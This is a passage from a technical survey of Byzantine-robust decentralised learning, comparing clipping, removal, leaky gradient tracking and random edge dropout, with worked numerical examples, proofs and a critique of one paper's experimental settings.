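τ² = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², summed over those it kept.

In the last example this gives 1.67, a little below the calculated 1.87. An attacker cannot enlarge the radius by sending a distant message, but can slow agreement by sending the agent's own value back, which reduces the radius to 1. The rule needs an upper limit on the Byzantine weight, but can be used without knowing which neighbours are honest. He et al. say the rule generally gives a slightly smaller radius than their theory requires, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

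They also found that constant radii between 0.1 and 10 gave similar accuracy against three attacks. Wu and colleagues got much worse results with constant radii when attackers sent negated models, possibly because their step size shrank over time while the radius did not. The calculated radius shrinks as the honest agents converge, but with a fixed radius, attackers can keep pushing those agents by ωτ in every round, even after the honest steps have become smaller than that.

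### Removing, clipping, or both?

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024), each honest agent first removes suspicious neighbours' values, then clips the remaining ones to within a chosen radius of its own. Yang and Ghaderi prove that this method converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point for non-convex losses.

Whether removal helps depends on the attack. Take the agent at 0 again, with honest neighbours at 1, 2 and 3. Suppose it removes the farthest message, keeps that message's weight for itself and clips the rest at τ = 2:

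| False value | Clip only | Remove only | Remove, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| −2.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Ignoring the attacker would give 1.2. Removal eliminates the obvious attack. When the attacker sends −2.9 instead, the agent removes the honest 3 and loses all of its influence, while clipping would have preserved most of it. Clipping after removal limits the damage from any false messages that remain, but cannot restore an honest message that was removed.

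Gaucher and colleagues' best practical rule clips the differences without removing any, and sets the radius from the received messages. Starting with the longest difference, the agent adds up the weights until the total reaches at least 2ω, and uses the length of the last difference added as the radius. Here the two longest differences are 100 and 3, so the radius is 3 and the agent moves to 0.6, as far as any fixed radius allowed. The agent needs an upper bound on ω but need not know who is honest.

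The factor of 2 ensures that at least half of the weight at or beyond the radius is honest. Each of these honest messages still contributes length τ, which offsets the attackers' contribution of at most ωτ. The remaining error is no more than the full contribution of honest messages whose total weight is at most 2ω. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2ω) × s. An agent that knew who was honest could achieve √ω × s, as calculated above.

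These two error bounds lead to the limits in the section on threat models. Let D² be the honest agents' consensus error, and let Q be the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all honest links. By the definition of the algebraic connectivity μ₂, Q ≥ μ₂D². If the agents take a small mixing step η, their honest pulls reduce D² by about 2ηQ. Let each agent's squared error be at most rωs², where r is 1 for the agent that knows who is honest and 2 for the practical rule. Adding s² over all agents counts every link twice, so the total squared error is at most 2rωQ, and the errors raise D² by at most

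2ηD√(2rωQ).

The honest pulls are stronger if Q > 2rωD², which always holds when μ₂ > 2rω. This second condition becomes μ₂ > 2ω for r = 1, which is the limit for any algorithm, and μ₂ > 4ω for r = 2.

This improves on ClippedGossip's guarantee mainly in poorly connected networks. If the link weights are those of the mixing matrix, μ₂ is at least γ, and the two are equal for the pair of groups joined by one edge. In that network, Gaucher and colleagues' rule tolerates a Byzantine weight of up to 0.0154/4, or about 0.004, while ClippedGossip's guarantee requires a weight of order 0.00024. An ordinary Byzantine neighbour there has weight 1/11, or about 0.09, so neither guarantee would cover even one attacker.

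The table compares what the authors prove. The errors are not directly comparable, because the papers define heterogeneity differently and several omit constants.

| Method | Main conditions | What each agent must know | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean at a server (Allouah and colleagues) | Smooth losses, fewer than half Byzantine | Number of attackers (known to the server) | Squared gradient of order κζ², with κ of order b/n if b is well below n/2 |
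| BRIDGE (Fang and colleagues) | Strongly convex or some non-convex losses, one data distribution, more than 2b neighbours, strong connectivity | Limit on Byzantine neighbours | Statistical error that shrinks with more data |
| IOS (Wu and colleagues) | Smooth losses, very small Byzantine weight | Limit on Byzantine neighbours | Squared gradient of order ρ²N(1 + Δ)(σ² + ζ²) |
| ClippedGossip (He and colleagues) | Smooth losses, connected honest network, ω of order γ² | Distances to its honest neighbours | Squared gradient of order ωζ²/γ² |
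| Remove-then-clip (Yang and Ghaderi) | Non-convex losses | A suitable radius | Neighbourhood of a stationary point |
| Practical clipping rule (Gaucher and colleagues) | Smooth losses, 4ω < μ₂ | Limit on Byzantine weight | Squared gradient with a part proportional to ζ², growing as ω approaches its limit |

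## Why does Byzantine error build up in a gradient tracker, and what does a leak change?

Clipping limits how far a false message can move an agent in one round. This also limits the lasting damage in decentralised SGD with a strongly convex loss, but not in gradient tracking, because the tracker update adds each round's error to all the earlier ones.

### How the error adds up

Suppose honest agent i has one Byzantine neighbour, which has weight ωᵢ and sends the false tracker ỹᵢ(t). The agent computes

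yᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + ωᵢ ỹᵢ(t) + gᵢ(t+1) − gᵢ(t),

where the sum covers the honest agents, including i itself. The false term splits into two parts, ωᵢ yᵢ(t) and ωᵢ (ỹᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)). The first has the same effect as if agent i had kept the neighbour's weight for itself. If W is symmetric, the honest agents' weights are then doubly stochastic, and mixing leaves their mean alone. Only the second part can shift the mean. Averaging over the honest agents gives

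ȳ(t+1) = ȳ(t) + e(t) + ḡ(t+1) − ḡ(t),

where e(t) is the average of ωᵢ (ỹᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)), counting zero for agents without a Byzantine neighbour. The tracking drift is s(t) = ȳ(t) − ḡ(t), so

s(t+1) = s(t) + e(t).

The drift starts at zero and is therefore the sum of all past errors. Nothing in the recursion reduces it.

Dezhboro and colleagues clip each incoming tracker to within τ = 1.5 of the receiver's own. In their network, each agent has four neighbours with weight 0.2 each. The four attackers have at most 16 links to the 16 honest agents, so honest agents give Byzantine neighbours a total weight of at most 0.2 on average, even if some have two such neighbours. The attackers can therefore shift the honest agents' average tracker by up to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 per round. If they always push in the same direction, the drift can reach 30 after 100 rounds and 300 after 1,000.

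To see what this does to the model, suppose all honest agents have the loss (x − 3)² and α = 1/6, as in an earlier example, and the attackers add 0.3 to the common tracker in every round. The update becomes

y(t+1) = (1 − 2α) y(t) + 0.3 = (2/3) y(t) + 0.3,

so the tracker settles at 0.9. It stays small, but because it never reaches zero, the model keeps moving, by −0.15 per round. After 100 rounds, the model is about 14.6 away from the right answer. A check for unusually large trackers would not detect this. A smaller step size would not help either, because the speed is the error per round divided by the curvature of the loss, whatever α is.

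Decentralised SGD behaves differently under an attack of the same size. The attackers can corrupt only the models there, so suppose they push the common model up by 0.3 in every round. The model settles where the gradient step cancels the push:

2α(x − 3) = 0.3, which gives x = 3.9.

The false push enters the average model just as it entered the average tracker. But each agent then computes a new gradient at the displaced model, and this gradient pulls the model back toward 3, more strongly the farther away it is. Nothing similar corrects the tracker, because its update adds only the change in the gradient since the last round, which is the same whether or not the average tracker is already wrong.

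### Why small, persistent attacks do more harm

Tracker errors in random directions partly cancel, so they build up much more slowly than errors in a constant direction. Pu (2020), in *A Robust Gradient Tracking Method for Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks*, finds that the variance of the accumulated random error from noisy links still grows without limit. *Distributed Dual Gradient Tracking for Economic Dispatch in Power Systems with Noisy Information* (2021) reports the same problem in sharing load between power generators.

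A large attack can also stop on its own. Suppose the attackers in the last example send −5 times the honest tracker. Clipping reduces the push to 0.3 per round, always in the direction opposite to the current tracker. The tracker reaches zero early, so the false messages also shrink to zero, and the model stops at about 2.25. A constant push of 0.03 does the same damage after about 50 rounds, and the damage continues to grow after that.

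Inner-product manipulation (IPM) loses its effect as the trackers approach zero, while ALIE can keep shifting their average because gradient noise keeps the trackers apart. Dezhboro and colleagues' bound on the disagreement between trackers does not shrink with the step size. With the multiplier z = 0.16 and a Byzantine weight of 0.2, ALIE shifts each coordinate of the average tracker by 0.032 standard deviations per round, or 3.2 after 100 rounds. This fits their finding that the method without a leak collapses under ALIE.

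Small messages also make it easier for an attacker to stay connected. If a defence lets full-size messages through in only one round out of 20, they add an average of 0.015 per round, while messages a tenth as large that always get through add 0.03.

Cutting off an attacker late does not remove the drift it has already caused. If the honest agents ignore it from round 100 onwards, the drift stays at 30, and they converge to a model where the average gradient is −30 instead of zero. Dezhboro and colleagues' guarantee for complete isolation assumes that no Byzantine message ever enters the trackers.

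### The leaky tracker

Dezhboro and colleagues call their method GT-PD, for gradient tracking with probabilistic edge dropout, because it randomly ignores links as well as clipping messages. A second version, GT-PD-L, adds a leak β between 0 and 1:

yᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ clip(yⱼ(t)) + gᵢ(t+1) − (1 − β) gᵢ(t).

Here the sum covers all neighbours, and clip means self-centred clipping. Each agent keeps only a share 1 − β of the mixed trackers. It also subtracts only that share of its old gradient, so that without an attack the average tracker still equals the average gradient. Averaging over the honest agents as before gives

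s(t+1) = (1 − β)(s(t) + e(t)).

(Clipping between honest agents cancels in this average if they all use the same radius.) Let ζ be the Byzantine weight times τ, the most that the attackers can add per round. (This ζ is unrelated to the heterogeneity limit ζ² in earlier sections.) An error from k rounds ago has shrunk by a factor of (1 − β)ᵏ, so the drift is at most

ζ[(1 − β) + (1 − β)² + (1 − β)³ + …] = (1 − β)ζ/β.

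With ζ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 2.7. The table shows the largest possible drift after different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds | No leak | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 30 | 18.8 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 29.7 | 2.7 | 0.30 |

The leak makes little difference in the first few rounds, so a short experiment could miss its benefit. The leak also removes drift left over from an attack. With β = 0.1, a drift of 2.7 falls below 0.1 within 32 rounds after the attack stops.

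Dezhboro and colleagues define ζ using the largest Byzantine weight of any honest agent, which loosens their bound. If one agent in their network has two Byzantine neighbours, its Byzantine weight of 0.4 doubles the bound to 5.4, although the average over the honest agents still cannot exceed 2.7.

### What the leak costs

The leak also discards honest information. Suppose that nobody attacks and the models have stopped moving, so the gradients are constant. The trackers then satisfy y = (1 − β)Wy + βg, or

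y = βg + β(1 − β)Wg + β(1 − β)²W²g + …

In a tracker with leak β, the agent's own gradient has weight β, gradients mixed once have weight β(1 − β), and so on. Plain gradient tracking is the case β = 0, where the trackers can all reach the same value. At β = 1, each tracker is the agent's own gradient, and the method becomes decentralised SGD with clipped models. A leak between 0 and 1 brings back part of the error caused by differences between agents' data.

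The network determines how much of the error returns. If mixing multiplies a pattern of disagreement by λ in each round, the trackers retain a share β/(1 − (1 − β)λ) of that pattern in the gradients. For β = 0.1, the share is 10% when one round of mixing produces full agreement (λ = 0) and 25% for the line of three agents (λ = 2/3). It rises to 88% for two groups of ten agents joined by one edge (λ ≈ 0.985), so even a modest leak removes most of the benefit of tracking on such a network.

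The two agents from the first section, with losses ½x² and (3/2)(x − 4)² and α = 1/6, show both effects. Suppose that each gives the other weight 0.5, a Byzantine neighbour 0.2 and itself 0.3. The attacker pushes both trackers up by 0.3 per round, and for simplicity clipping affects only its messages. The right answer is 3, and agent 1 has the larger error:

| β | Largest drift | Agent 1's error without an attack | Agent 1's error under attack |
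|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 29.7 | 0.01 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without an attack, the agents stop exactly where decentralised SGD would stop with a step size of αβ instead of α. Under attack, a leak of 0.1 is much worse than no tracking (β = 1), and the best leak, about 0.5, is only slightly better than no tracking. With a tenth of the Byzantine weight, the best leak would be about 0.15 and would give an error of 0.20, a third of the error at β = 1. Leaky tracking is therefore worthwhile only if heterogeneity is large compared with what the attackers can inject. Dezhboro and colleagues' experiments compare β = 0.1 with β = 0 but not with β = 1, so they don't show whether a leaky tracker does better than no tracker behind the same defences.

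The leak does nothing about false models. If the attacker in this example pushes the models by 0.3 per round instead, the average model ends up about 0.9 too high for every β. Dezhboro and colleagues' bound on the final squared error has a separate term for each channel, along with terms for noise, heterogeneity and the network:

- 36ζ²/(α²μ²) for false models
- 32(1 − β)²ζ²/(β²μ²) for false trackers

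With their settings of α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the first term is about 5.6 times the second, so a larger leak would barely lower the bound. A smaller step size would raise the bound, because the agents would correct false models more slowly. The bound is useful only for showing how the error scales, since with ζ = 0.3 and their strong convexity constant of 0.01, the first term alone is about 13 million.

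The heterogeneity term is proportional to α²β²κ², which is the α²κ² term for decentralised SGD from the first section with αβ in place of α. It depends only on how far the honest gradients differ at the optimum, but the result requires a strongly convex average loss. For non-convex losses, a fixed leak would probably bring back the need to limit heterogeneity, because the leak retains part of decentralised SGD's bias. Armacki and colleagues avoid that need by using plain tracking.

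The leak also restricts the step size. The leaked term βgᵢ makes the trackers differ more when the models are far from the optimum. Different trackers pull the models apart, and the average gradient over scattered models is then inaccurate, which can keep the models far from the optimum. To make sure that this loop dies out, Dezhboro and colleagues require

αβ ≤ C(1 − q)²/(κL),

where q is the largest expected share of the squared disagreement that remains after a round of mixing. The constant C is at most about 0.0013. With κ = 100 and perfect mixing, a leak of 0.1 allows a step of at most 0.00013/L, and a leak of 0.01 allows one ten times larger.

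The theorem covers leaks up to 0.5. Its limits are sufficient but far from necessary. At β = 0.5, the two agents above still converge when αβ is more than 250 times its limit. Dezhboro and colleagues also use a larger step in their experiments than the theorem allows.

### Resets and cumulative tracking

Honest agents can also remove the drift by all replacing their trackers with their current gradients every R rounds. Dezhboro and colleagues mention such resets only to say that the leak makes them unnecessary, and prove nothing about them. By the same recursion, the drift between resets can grow to (R − 1)ζ, which is 2.7 for R = 10 and equals the limit for a leak of β = 1/R. Under a constant push, the drift with resets rises from 0 to 2.7 in each cycle and averages 1.35, while with the leak it stays near 2.7.

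The drawback of resets is that they can push agents apart after they have agreed. If the two agents above are both at x = 3 when they reset, they next move to 2.5 and 3.5, as they did under decentralised SGD, and then need several rounds of mixing to recover. In the two groups of ten, the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement shrinks by only about 1.5% per round, so with R = 10 the trackers would never come close to agreeing.

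The agents must also reset in the same round. If agent 1 reset alone at x = 3, its tracker would jump from 0 to 3 and the average would be wrong by 1.5, even with no attacker. Resets may be most useful when done once, after the honest agents cut off an attacker, because one reset clears all the drift the attacker left.

Work on noisy links offers a third option, cumulative tracking. In Pu's method, R-Push-Pull, each agent tracks the sum of all past gradients instead of the current one. In its simplest form, with cᵢ for this running total, the updates are

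cᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ(t) + gᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − α(cᵢ(t+1) − cᵢ(t)).

An error in a message stays in the running total, but the agents use only the change in that total. Averaging the first line gives c̄(t+1) − c̄(t) = ḡ(t) + e(t), so the average direction contains only the current round's error. For strongly convex losses and zero-mean noise, Pu proves that agents using a constant step size quickly reach a neighbourhood of the minimiser.

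Wang, Wang and Cao (2026), in *Noise-Robust Distributed Optimization Over Directed Graphs With Row Stochastic Matrices*, show that errors from earlier rounds remain in an ordinary tracker even if the weights on neighbours' messages shrink to zero over time. They combine shrinking weights with the cumulative method and prove convergence to the exact minimiser, again for noise that averages to zero, but the error shrinks only at a rate close to t^(−1/3).

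Byzantine errors need not average to zero, so neither proof covers them. The averaging argument for cumulative tracking still holds, and it would stop the error from accumulating, limiting it in the average direction to ζ, compared with 9ζ for a leak of 0.1. But the clipping radius might have to be larger when agents hold unequal data. When the two agents above are at rest, their ordinary trackers are equal, but their running totals differ by 6, as their gradients do. A radius of 1.5 would clip every honest message and prevent the agents from fully cancelling their unequal gradients, while a radius of 6 would let an attacker with weight 0.2 inject an error of up to 1.2 per round.

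### Wrong gradients do not build up

False gradients are much less harmful to a tracker than false messages. If the agents exchange trackers correctly, the average tracker equals the average of whatever gradients they feed into it. Suppose one of ten agents always computes a gradient that is too large by 3. The average tracker is too large by 0.3 in both round 1 and round 100, because each update subtracts the old gradient along with its error. If false messages instead added 0.3 to the average tracker every round, the error would reach 30 by round 100.

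Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients*, study such errors for non-convex losses. Gradients can be systematically wrong without any attacker, for instance because agents compress them to save bandwidth. The squared bias of each agent may be up to

M‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² + B²,

where M sets the part that grows with the gradient and B is a fixed amount. Their method, Biased-DMT, tracks a smoothed version of the gradients. Its final error is of order M × heterogeneity + B², provided that M is at most 1/256. For decentralised SGD with biased gradients, they cite a bound with the same two terms plus heterogeneity divided by the squared spectral gap. Tracking thus keeps its advantage on unequal data when the bias is a fixed amount, and loses some of it when the bias grows with the gradient.

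If agent 1 reports only 90% of its gradient and agent 2 reports all of its own, the reported gradients at x = 3 are 2.7 and −3. They no longer cancel, so the agents settle at 3.08 instead of 3. If both agents had the same minimiser, their gradients there would be zero, and scaling them would not matter.

A leak limits the error in the average tracker, so a Byzantine attack behaves more like a bias that does not accumulate. Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to that case, because it assumes that all messages between agents are correct. An agent that has poisoned data but follows the algorithm adds only a bias that does not accumulate, so a gradient-tracking method could pass a data-poisoning test and still fail against an attacker that falsifies its trackers.

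## What do clipping and random edge dropout add to gradient tracking?

A leak keeps the tracking drift below (1 − β)ζ/β, so the remaining damage depends on ζ, the most that attackers can add to the honest average in one round. A defence can reduce that damage by shrinking false messages or using them less often. GT-PD, the method of Dezhboro and colleagues, does both by clipping messages and ignoring some links at random (edge dropout). A variant, GT-PD-L, also includes the leak.

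### One round of the algorithm

In each round, an honest agent i does the following:

1. It sends its model and tracker to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. For each neighbour j, it calculates a retention probability pᵢⱼ from the previous round's messages. (In the first round, every pᵢⱼ is 1.)
3. Agents i and j flip a shared coin ξᵢⱼ, which is 1 with probability pᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, they ignore each other's messages in this round.
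4. It clips each remaining model to within τ of its own model, and each remaining tracker to within τ of its own tracker.
5. It averages the clipped models, adding the weight of any ignored neighbour to its own, and takes a step against its tracker.
6. It computes a gradient at the new model and updates its tracker.

In symbols, with clip defined as for ClippedGossip,

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τ) − α yᵢ(t)

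yᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β)[yᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ clip(yⱼ(t) − yᵢ(t), τ)] + gᵢ(t+1) − (1 − β) gᵢ(t).

GT-PD is the case β = 0. Suppose an agent has model 2 and tracker −2, and a Byzantine neighbour with weight 0.2 sends it the model −10 and the tracker 10. With a clipping threshold of τ = 1.5, both differences shrink from 12 to 1.5 in size, so the false messages change the model by −0.3 and the tracker by 0.3. If the coin comes up 0, the edge is dropped and the messages have no effect on the model or the tracker.

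The agents exchange messages before they flip the coins, so dropout does not reduce communication.

### Why the honest average stays correct

Rules that discard suspicious messages usually destroy double stochasticity, so the honest average shifts even without an attack. Edge dropout preserves double stochasticity. Let W(t) be the matrix with off-diagonal entries wᵢⱼξᵢⱼ and diagonal entries 1 − Σⱼ wᵢⱼξᵢⱼ, summed over agent i's neighbours. Each row sums to one by the definition of the diagonal entry. W(t) is symmetric because W is symmetric and both ends of a link use the same ξᵢⱼ, so its columns also sum to one. No entry is negative, because dropping a link can only increase the diagonal entries.

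Suppose random edge dropout removes the link between agents 2 and 3 in the line of three agents that hold 0, 3 and 9. Agent 1 moves to 1, agent 2 moves to 2 and agent 3 stays at 9, so the mean remains 4. Iterative outlier scissor would not guarantee that the mean stays the same.

As with ClippedGossip, clipping between honest agents does not shift the average if they all use the same radius. To prove this, let c = min(1, τ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖) be the factor by which clipping shortens the difference between honest agents i and j. Clipping changes agent i's update by

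wᵢⱼ(c − 1)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

and agent j's by wᵢⱼ(c − 1)(xᵢ − xⱼ), because the distance, the weight and the radius are the same from both sides. The two changes add up to zero. Clipping therefore works like a smaller weight on the link: if two honest models are 6 apart and τ = 1.5, a weight of 0.2 has the effect of 0.05. This can slow agreement but cannot bias the average. A link to a Byzantine agent has only one honest end, so nothing cancels the change there.

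In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) find two drawbacks of using a common clipping radius in plain averaging. The agents have to coordinate on the radius, and a radius small enough to control the attackers can stop the honest agents from agreeing. In their example, one honest agent holds 1, all other honest agents hold 0, and the attackers send 0. The attackers have more links than the agent holding 1 has honest neighbours. A rule that clips at least as many links as the attackers control must then reduce the radius to zero, so no honest agent changes its value. GT-PD avoids this deadlock because its radius is fixed, but this also means that the attackers' push never has to shrink.

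### The two-channel trust score

The retention probability depends on how much the two agents' messages differed in the previous round. For the models, the difference is

Sˣ = ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / (½(‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖²) + ηₓ²),

and Sʸ is the same expression for the trackers, with its own constant η. The constants prevent division by zero when the vectors are short. The trust score is the sum S = Sˣ + Sʸ, so a high score means low trust. The retention probability is

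p = 1 if S ≤ S₀, and p = exp(−λ(S − S₀)) if S > S₀.

The tolerance S₀ is the difference that an agent accepts without penalty, and the sensitivity λ sets how quickly retention falls beyond it. (This λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues in earlier sections.)

Each channel contributes between 0 and 4. Identical vectors score 0, perpendicular vectors of equal length score 2, and exact opposites score 4. The total is at most 8, so no link's retention probability falls below exp(−λ(8 − S₀)). The table uses the settings Dezhboro and colleagues give for their experiments, λ = 1 and S₀ = 3, and assumes that η is negligible. In the last column, the attacker falsifies one channel and copies the receiver's own vector in the other.

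| False message, compared with the receiver's own vector | Score per channel | Retention, both channels false | Retention, one channel false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, same length | 2.00 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −0.1 times | 2.40 | 0.17 | 1 |
| −1 times | 4.00 | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| −5 times | 2.77 | 0.08 | 1 |
| −100 times | 2.04 | 0.34 | 1 |

Enlarging a false message makes it look less suspicious, because the score divides by the message's length. An attacker that sends −100 times the receiver's vector keeps its link open about 50 times as often as one that sends −1 times the vector. If both messages are far enough from the receiver's vector to be clipped, they have the same effect after clipping.

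The score covers two channels to stop an attacker from sending false models while copying honest trackers, or the reverse. Dezhboro and colleagues prove that such an attack lowers retention whenever the score of the false channel alone exceeds S₀. With S₀ = 3, few attacks meet that condition. Among negated vectors, only those scaled by a factor between about 0.27 and 3.73 meet it, and every other false message in a single channel gets through in every round. S₀ would have to be below 2 to penalise a perpendicular message of the same length.

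A low tolerance has a cost too, because noisy gradients keep honest trackers apart even after the models have settled. Dezhboro and colleagues show that with S₀ = 0, honest agents would go on ignoring one another indefinitely. They therefore offer a rule for choosing the tolerance. If C and T are the long-run squared disagreements between honest models and between honest trackers, an honest link stays open with probability at least 1 − v/2 when

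S₀ ≥ (8/v)(C/ηₓ² + T/η_y²).

For S₀ = 3 and a 5% chance of closing an honest link (v = 0.1), η_y² must be at least 27 times T. This makes the score so insensitive that, among 16 honest agents, a false tracker could exceed the tolerance by itself only if it were about 36 times as far from the receiver's tracker as a typical honest tracker is from the mean.

Dezhboro and colleagues state a tolerance of S₀ = 3, but their experiments probably used S₀ = 0, because the reported retention figures do not fit the stated value. With λ = 1 and S₀ = 3, no link can have a retention probability below e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, yet they report an average below 0.004 for Byzantine links under inner-product manipulation. They also report averages of 0.13 to 0.21 for honest links and attribute these to honest scores lying near the tolerance, but such scores would give a retention probability near 1. With S₀ = 0, honest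 agents with similar models and unrelated trackers would have a score of 2 and a retention probability of e⁻², or 0.135, which is close to the averages reported for honest links.

### Why a distance-based score cannot isolate a mimic

An attacker that copies an honest agent's messages gets the same score as that agent, so any setting of λ and S₀ that cuts off the attacker also cuts off the honest agent. An attacker that sends each receiver a copy of that receiver's own model and tracker scores 0, so the link between them always stays open.

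ALIE attackers can look more trustworthy than honest agents, because their messages are close to the honest mean. Suppose each honest tracker consists of a common part of length 1 and independent noise of length 1, perpendicular to the common part and to other agents' noise. Two honest trackers have a score of 1 against each other, while an attacker that sends only the common part has a score of 0.67 against either of them. With no tolerance and identical models, the honest link is retained with probability 0.37 and the attacker's with probability 0.51. Dezhboro and colleagues report the same pattern under ALIE, with average retention of 0.33 for Byzantine links and 0.21 for honest ones. They acknowledge that no distance-based score can isolate an attacker that stays close to honest agents in both channels, and they rely on clipping and the leak to limit the harm.

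Better detection would not fully solve the problem, because honest agents can receive the same messages whichever neighbour is lying, as in the triangle example. He et al. show that if a single link joins two large honest groups, one Byzantine agent with one link into each group is enough to create this ambiguity.

The score also reacts one round late, which gives attackers another way to evade it. A Byzantine agent could send each receiver a copy of that receiver's own vectors in odd rounds and harmful messages in even ones. Its score before every even round would be 0, so the harmful messages would always get through. The link would often be closed in odd rounds, but the attacker sends nothing harmful then. In the experiments' network, this would add an average of up to 0.15 per round to the honest tracker, half the maximum. With β = 0.1, the drift would average about 1.35. Dezhboro and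 colleagues report that attackers using sign-flip against GT-PD-L get through in an average of 2.6% of rounds. Attackers that sent harmful messages every round and got through at that rate would cause an average drift of only about 0.07.

### What happens when Byzantine links are fully cut

To prove convergence, Dezhboro and colleagues adapt an analysis from Pu and Nedić's *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Tracking Methods* (2018). It follows three quantities: the squared distance from the average model to the optimum, the consensus error, and the disagreement between trackers. These affect one another through the feedback loop that limits the leaky tracker's step size. The loop is weaker without a leak, because an average model far from the optimum then increases the disagreement between trackers only through changes in the gradients.

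The proof puts the three quantities into a vector z and shows that

z(t+1) ≤ A z(t) + b,

where the matrix A describes these effects and b contains the noise and attacks that enter each round. If all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value, the errors shrink by a fixed factor per round until they are no larger than (I − A)⁻¹b.

Let N = n − b be the number of honest agents, where b is again the number of Byzantine ones, and let q again be the largest expected share of squared disagreement left after a round of mixing. For smooth losses with a strongly convex average and a small enough step size, the expected squared error when every Byzantine link is closed in every round is eventually of order

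ασ²/(μN) + α²κ²σ²/(1 − q)⁴.

Both terms come from gradient noise, so neither heterogeneity nor the attackers contribute. The first term is the error of a server that averages the gradients of the N honest agents. As α shrinks, the second term shrinks faster than the first, which is why Dezhboro and colleagues say that the method matches a server "to first order in the step size". With the constants from the proof, however, the second term is larger unless α is very small. For κ = 100, 16 honest agents and perfect mixing, α must be below about one millionth of 1/L.

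Closing Byzantine links does not slow agreement between honest agents. When an agent uses a Byzantine message, the effect is the same as if it had kept that neighbour's weight for itself and also received a push. Ignoring the message removes only the push, so q depends only on the links between honest agents.

This result describes an ideal case. As Dezhboro and colleagues point out, the retention probability never reaches zero, so their trust score cannot cut off an attacker completely. Even at the minimum retention probability of 0.0067, a maximal push adds an average of 0.002 per round to the tracker. Without a leak, the drift would reach about 2 after 1,000 rounds.

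### What happens when some false messages get through

For GT-PD-L with Byzantine links that are sometimes open, the expected squared error is eventually of order

ασ²/(μN) + ζ²/(α²μ²) + (1 − β)²ζ²/(β²μ²) + κ²ζ²/(1 − q)² + α²κ²(σ² + β²h)/(1 − q)⁴,

where h is the heterogeneity at the optimum, averaged over the honest agents. The second and third terms are the earlier ones for false models and false trackers, without their constants. Dezhboro and colleagues call (1 − β)ζ/β, whose square is in the third, the clipping-to-leak ratio. The fourth term comes from the disagreement that the attackers cause between honest models, and the last one includes the cost of the leak.

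This bound does not include the retention probability of Byzantine links, because the proof sets ζ to the full Byzantine weight times τ, as if those links were always open. In the theorem, dropout can only worsen the bound, because ignoring honest links raises q. The theory therefore shows a benefit from dropout when Byzantine links are always closed, but not when they are closed 99% of the time.

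Closing honest links can slow agreement considerably. Dezhboro and colleagues show that if every link stays open with the same probability p, the spectral gap of the average mixing matrix shrinks to p times its original size. For example, if honest links have weight 0.2 and the original gap is 0.1, each round with all links open removes 19% of the slowest-shrinking part of the squared disagreement. With p = 0.13, each round removes only about 2%.

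### The budget for Byzantine weight

The theorem assumes that clipping never affects an honest message. A larger clipping radius makes this assumption more likely to hold, but it also lets the attackers push the honest agents further apart, which then requires an even larger radius.

Suppose the honest agents should avoid clipping one another for K rounds, with a probability of failure of at most ε. Let D₀ bound their squared disagreement without an attack, and let D₁ be the amount that each unit of ζ² adds to it. Here ζ² = ω²τ², where ω is the largest Byzantine weight of any honest agent. The proof needs a radius that satisfies

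τ² ≥ (8(K + 1)/ε)(D₀ + ω²τ²D₁).

The radius appears on both sides. If the coefficient of τ² on the right is 1 or more, increasing the radius never helps. A solution exists only if

ω² < ε/(8(K + 1)D₁).

The Byzantine-weight budget is a limit on ω² that shrinks as 1/K, where K is the length of the run. The limit on the weight ω therefore shrinks as 1/√K, so a run 100 times as long allows only a tenth of the weight.

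The factor K + 1 appears because the proof adds up the probability of failure over all rounds. Dezhboro and colleagues call this dependence on the number of rounds an artefact of the proof, and leave to future work a version that holds for any number of rounds. The limits on Byzantine weight for ClippedGossip and for Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule do not tighten as training continues.

### Do the experiments satisfy the theory?

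Dezhboro and colleagues run their experiments on handwritten digits with the network of 20 agents described earlier, using α = 0.05, β = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and ζ of at least 0.3. The theoretical values in the table are calculated from their formulas and do not appear in their paper.

| Quantity | According to the theory | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Least retention probability of a link | e⁻⁵, about 0.0067 | Reported average for honest links: 0.13 to 0.21 |
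| Share of squared disagreement certain to disappear per round, on average | Less than 10⁻⁵² | About 0.02 in the example above |
| Step size times leak, αβ | At most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, even with perfect mixing | 0.005 in the experiments |
| Byzantine weight | Below 0.00036, even for 30 rounds and ε close to 1 | At least 0.2 in the experiments |
| First Byzantine term in the squared error | About 13 million | At most 461 for an untrained model |

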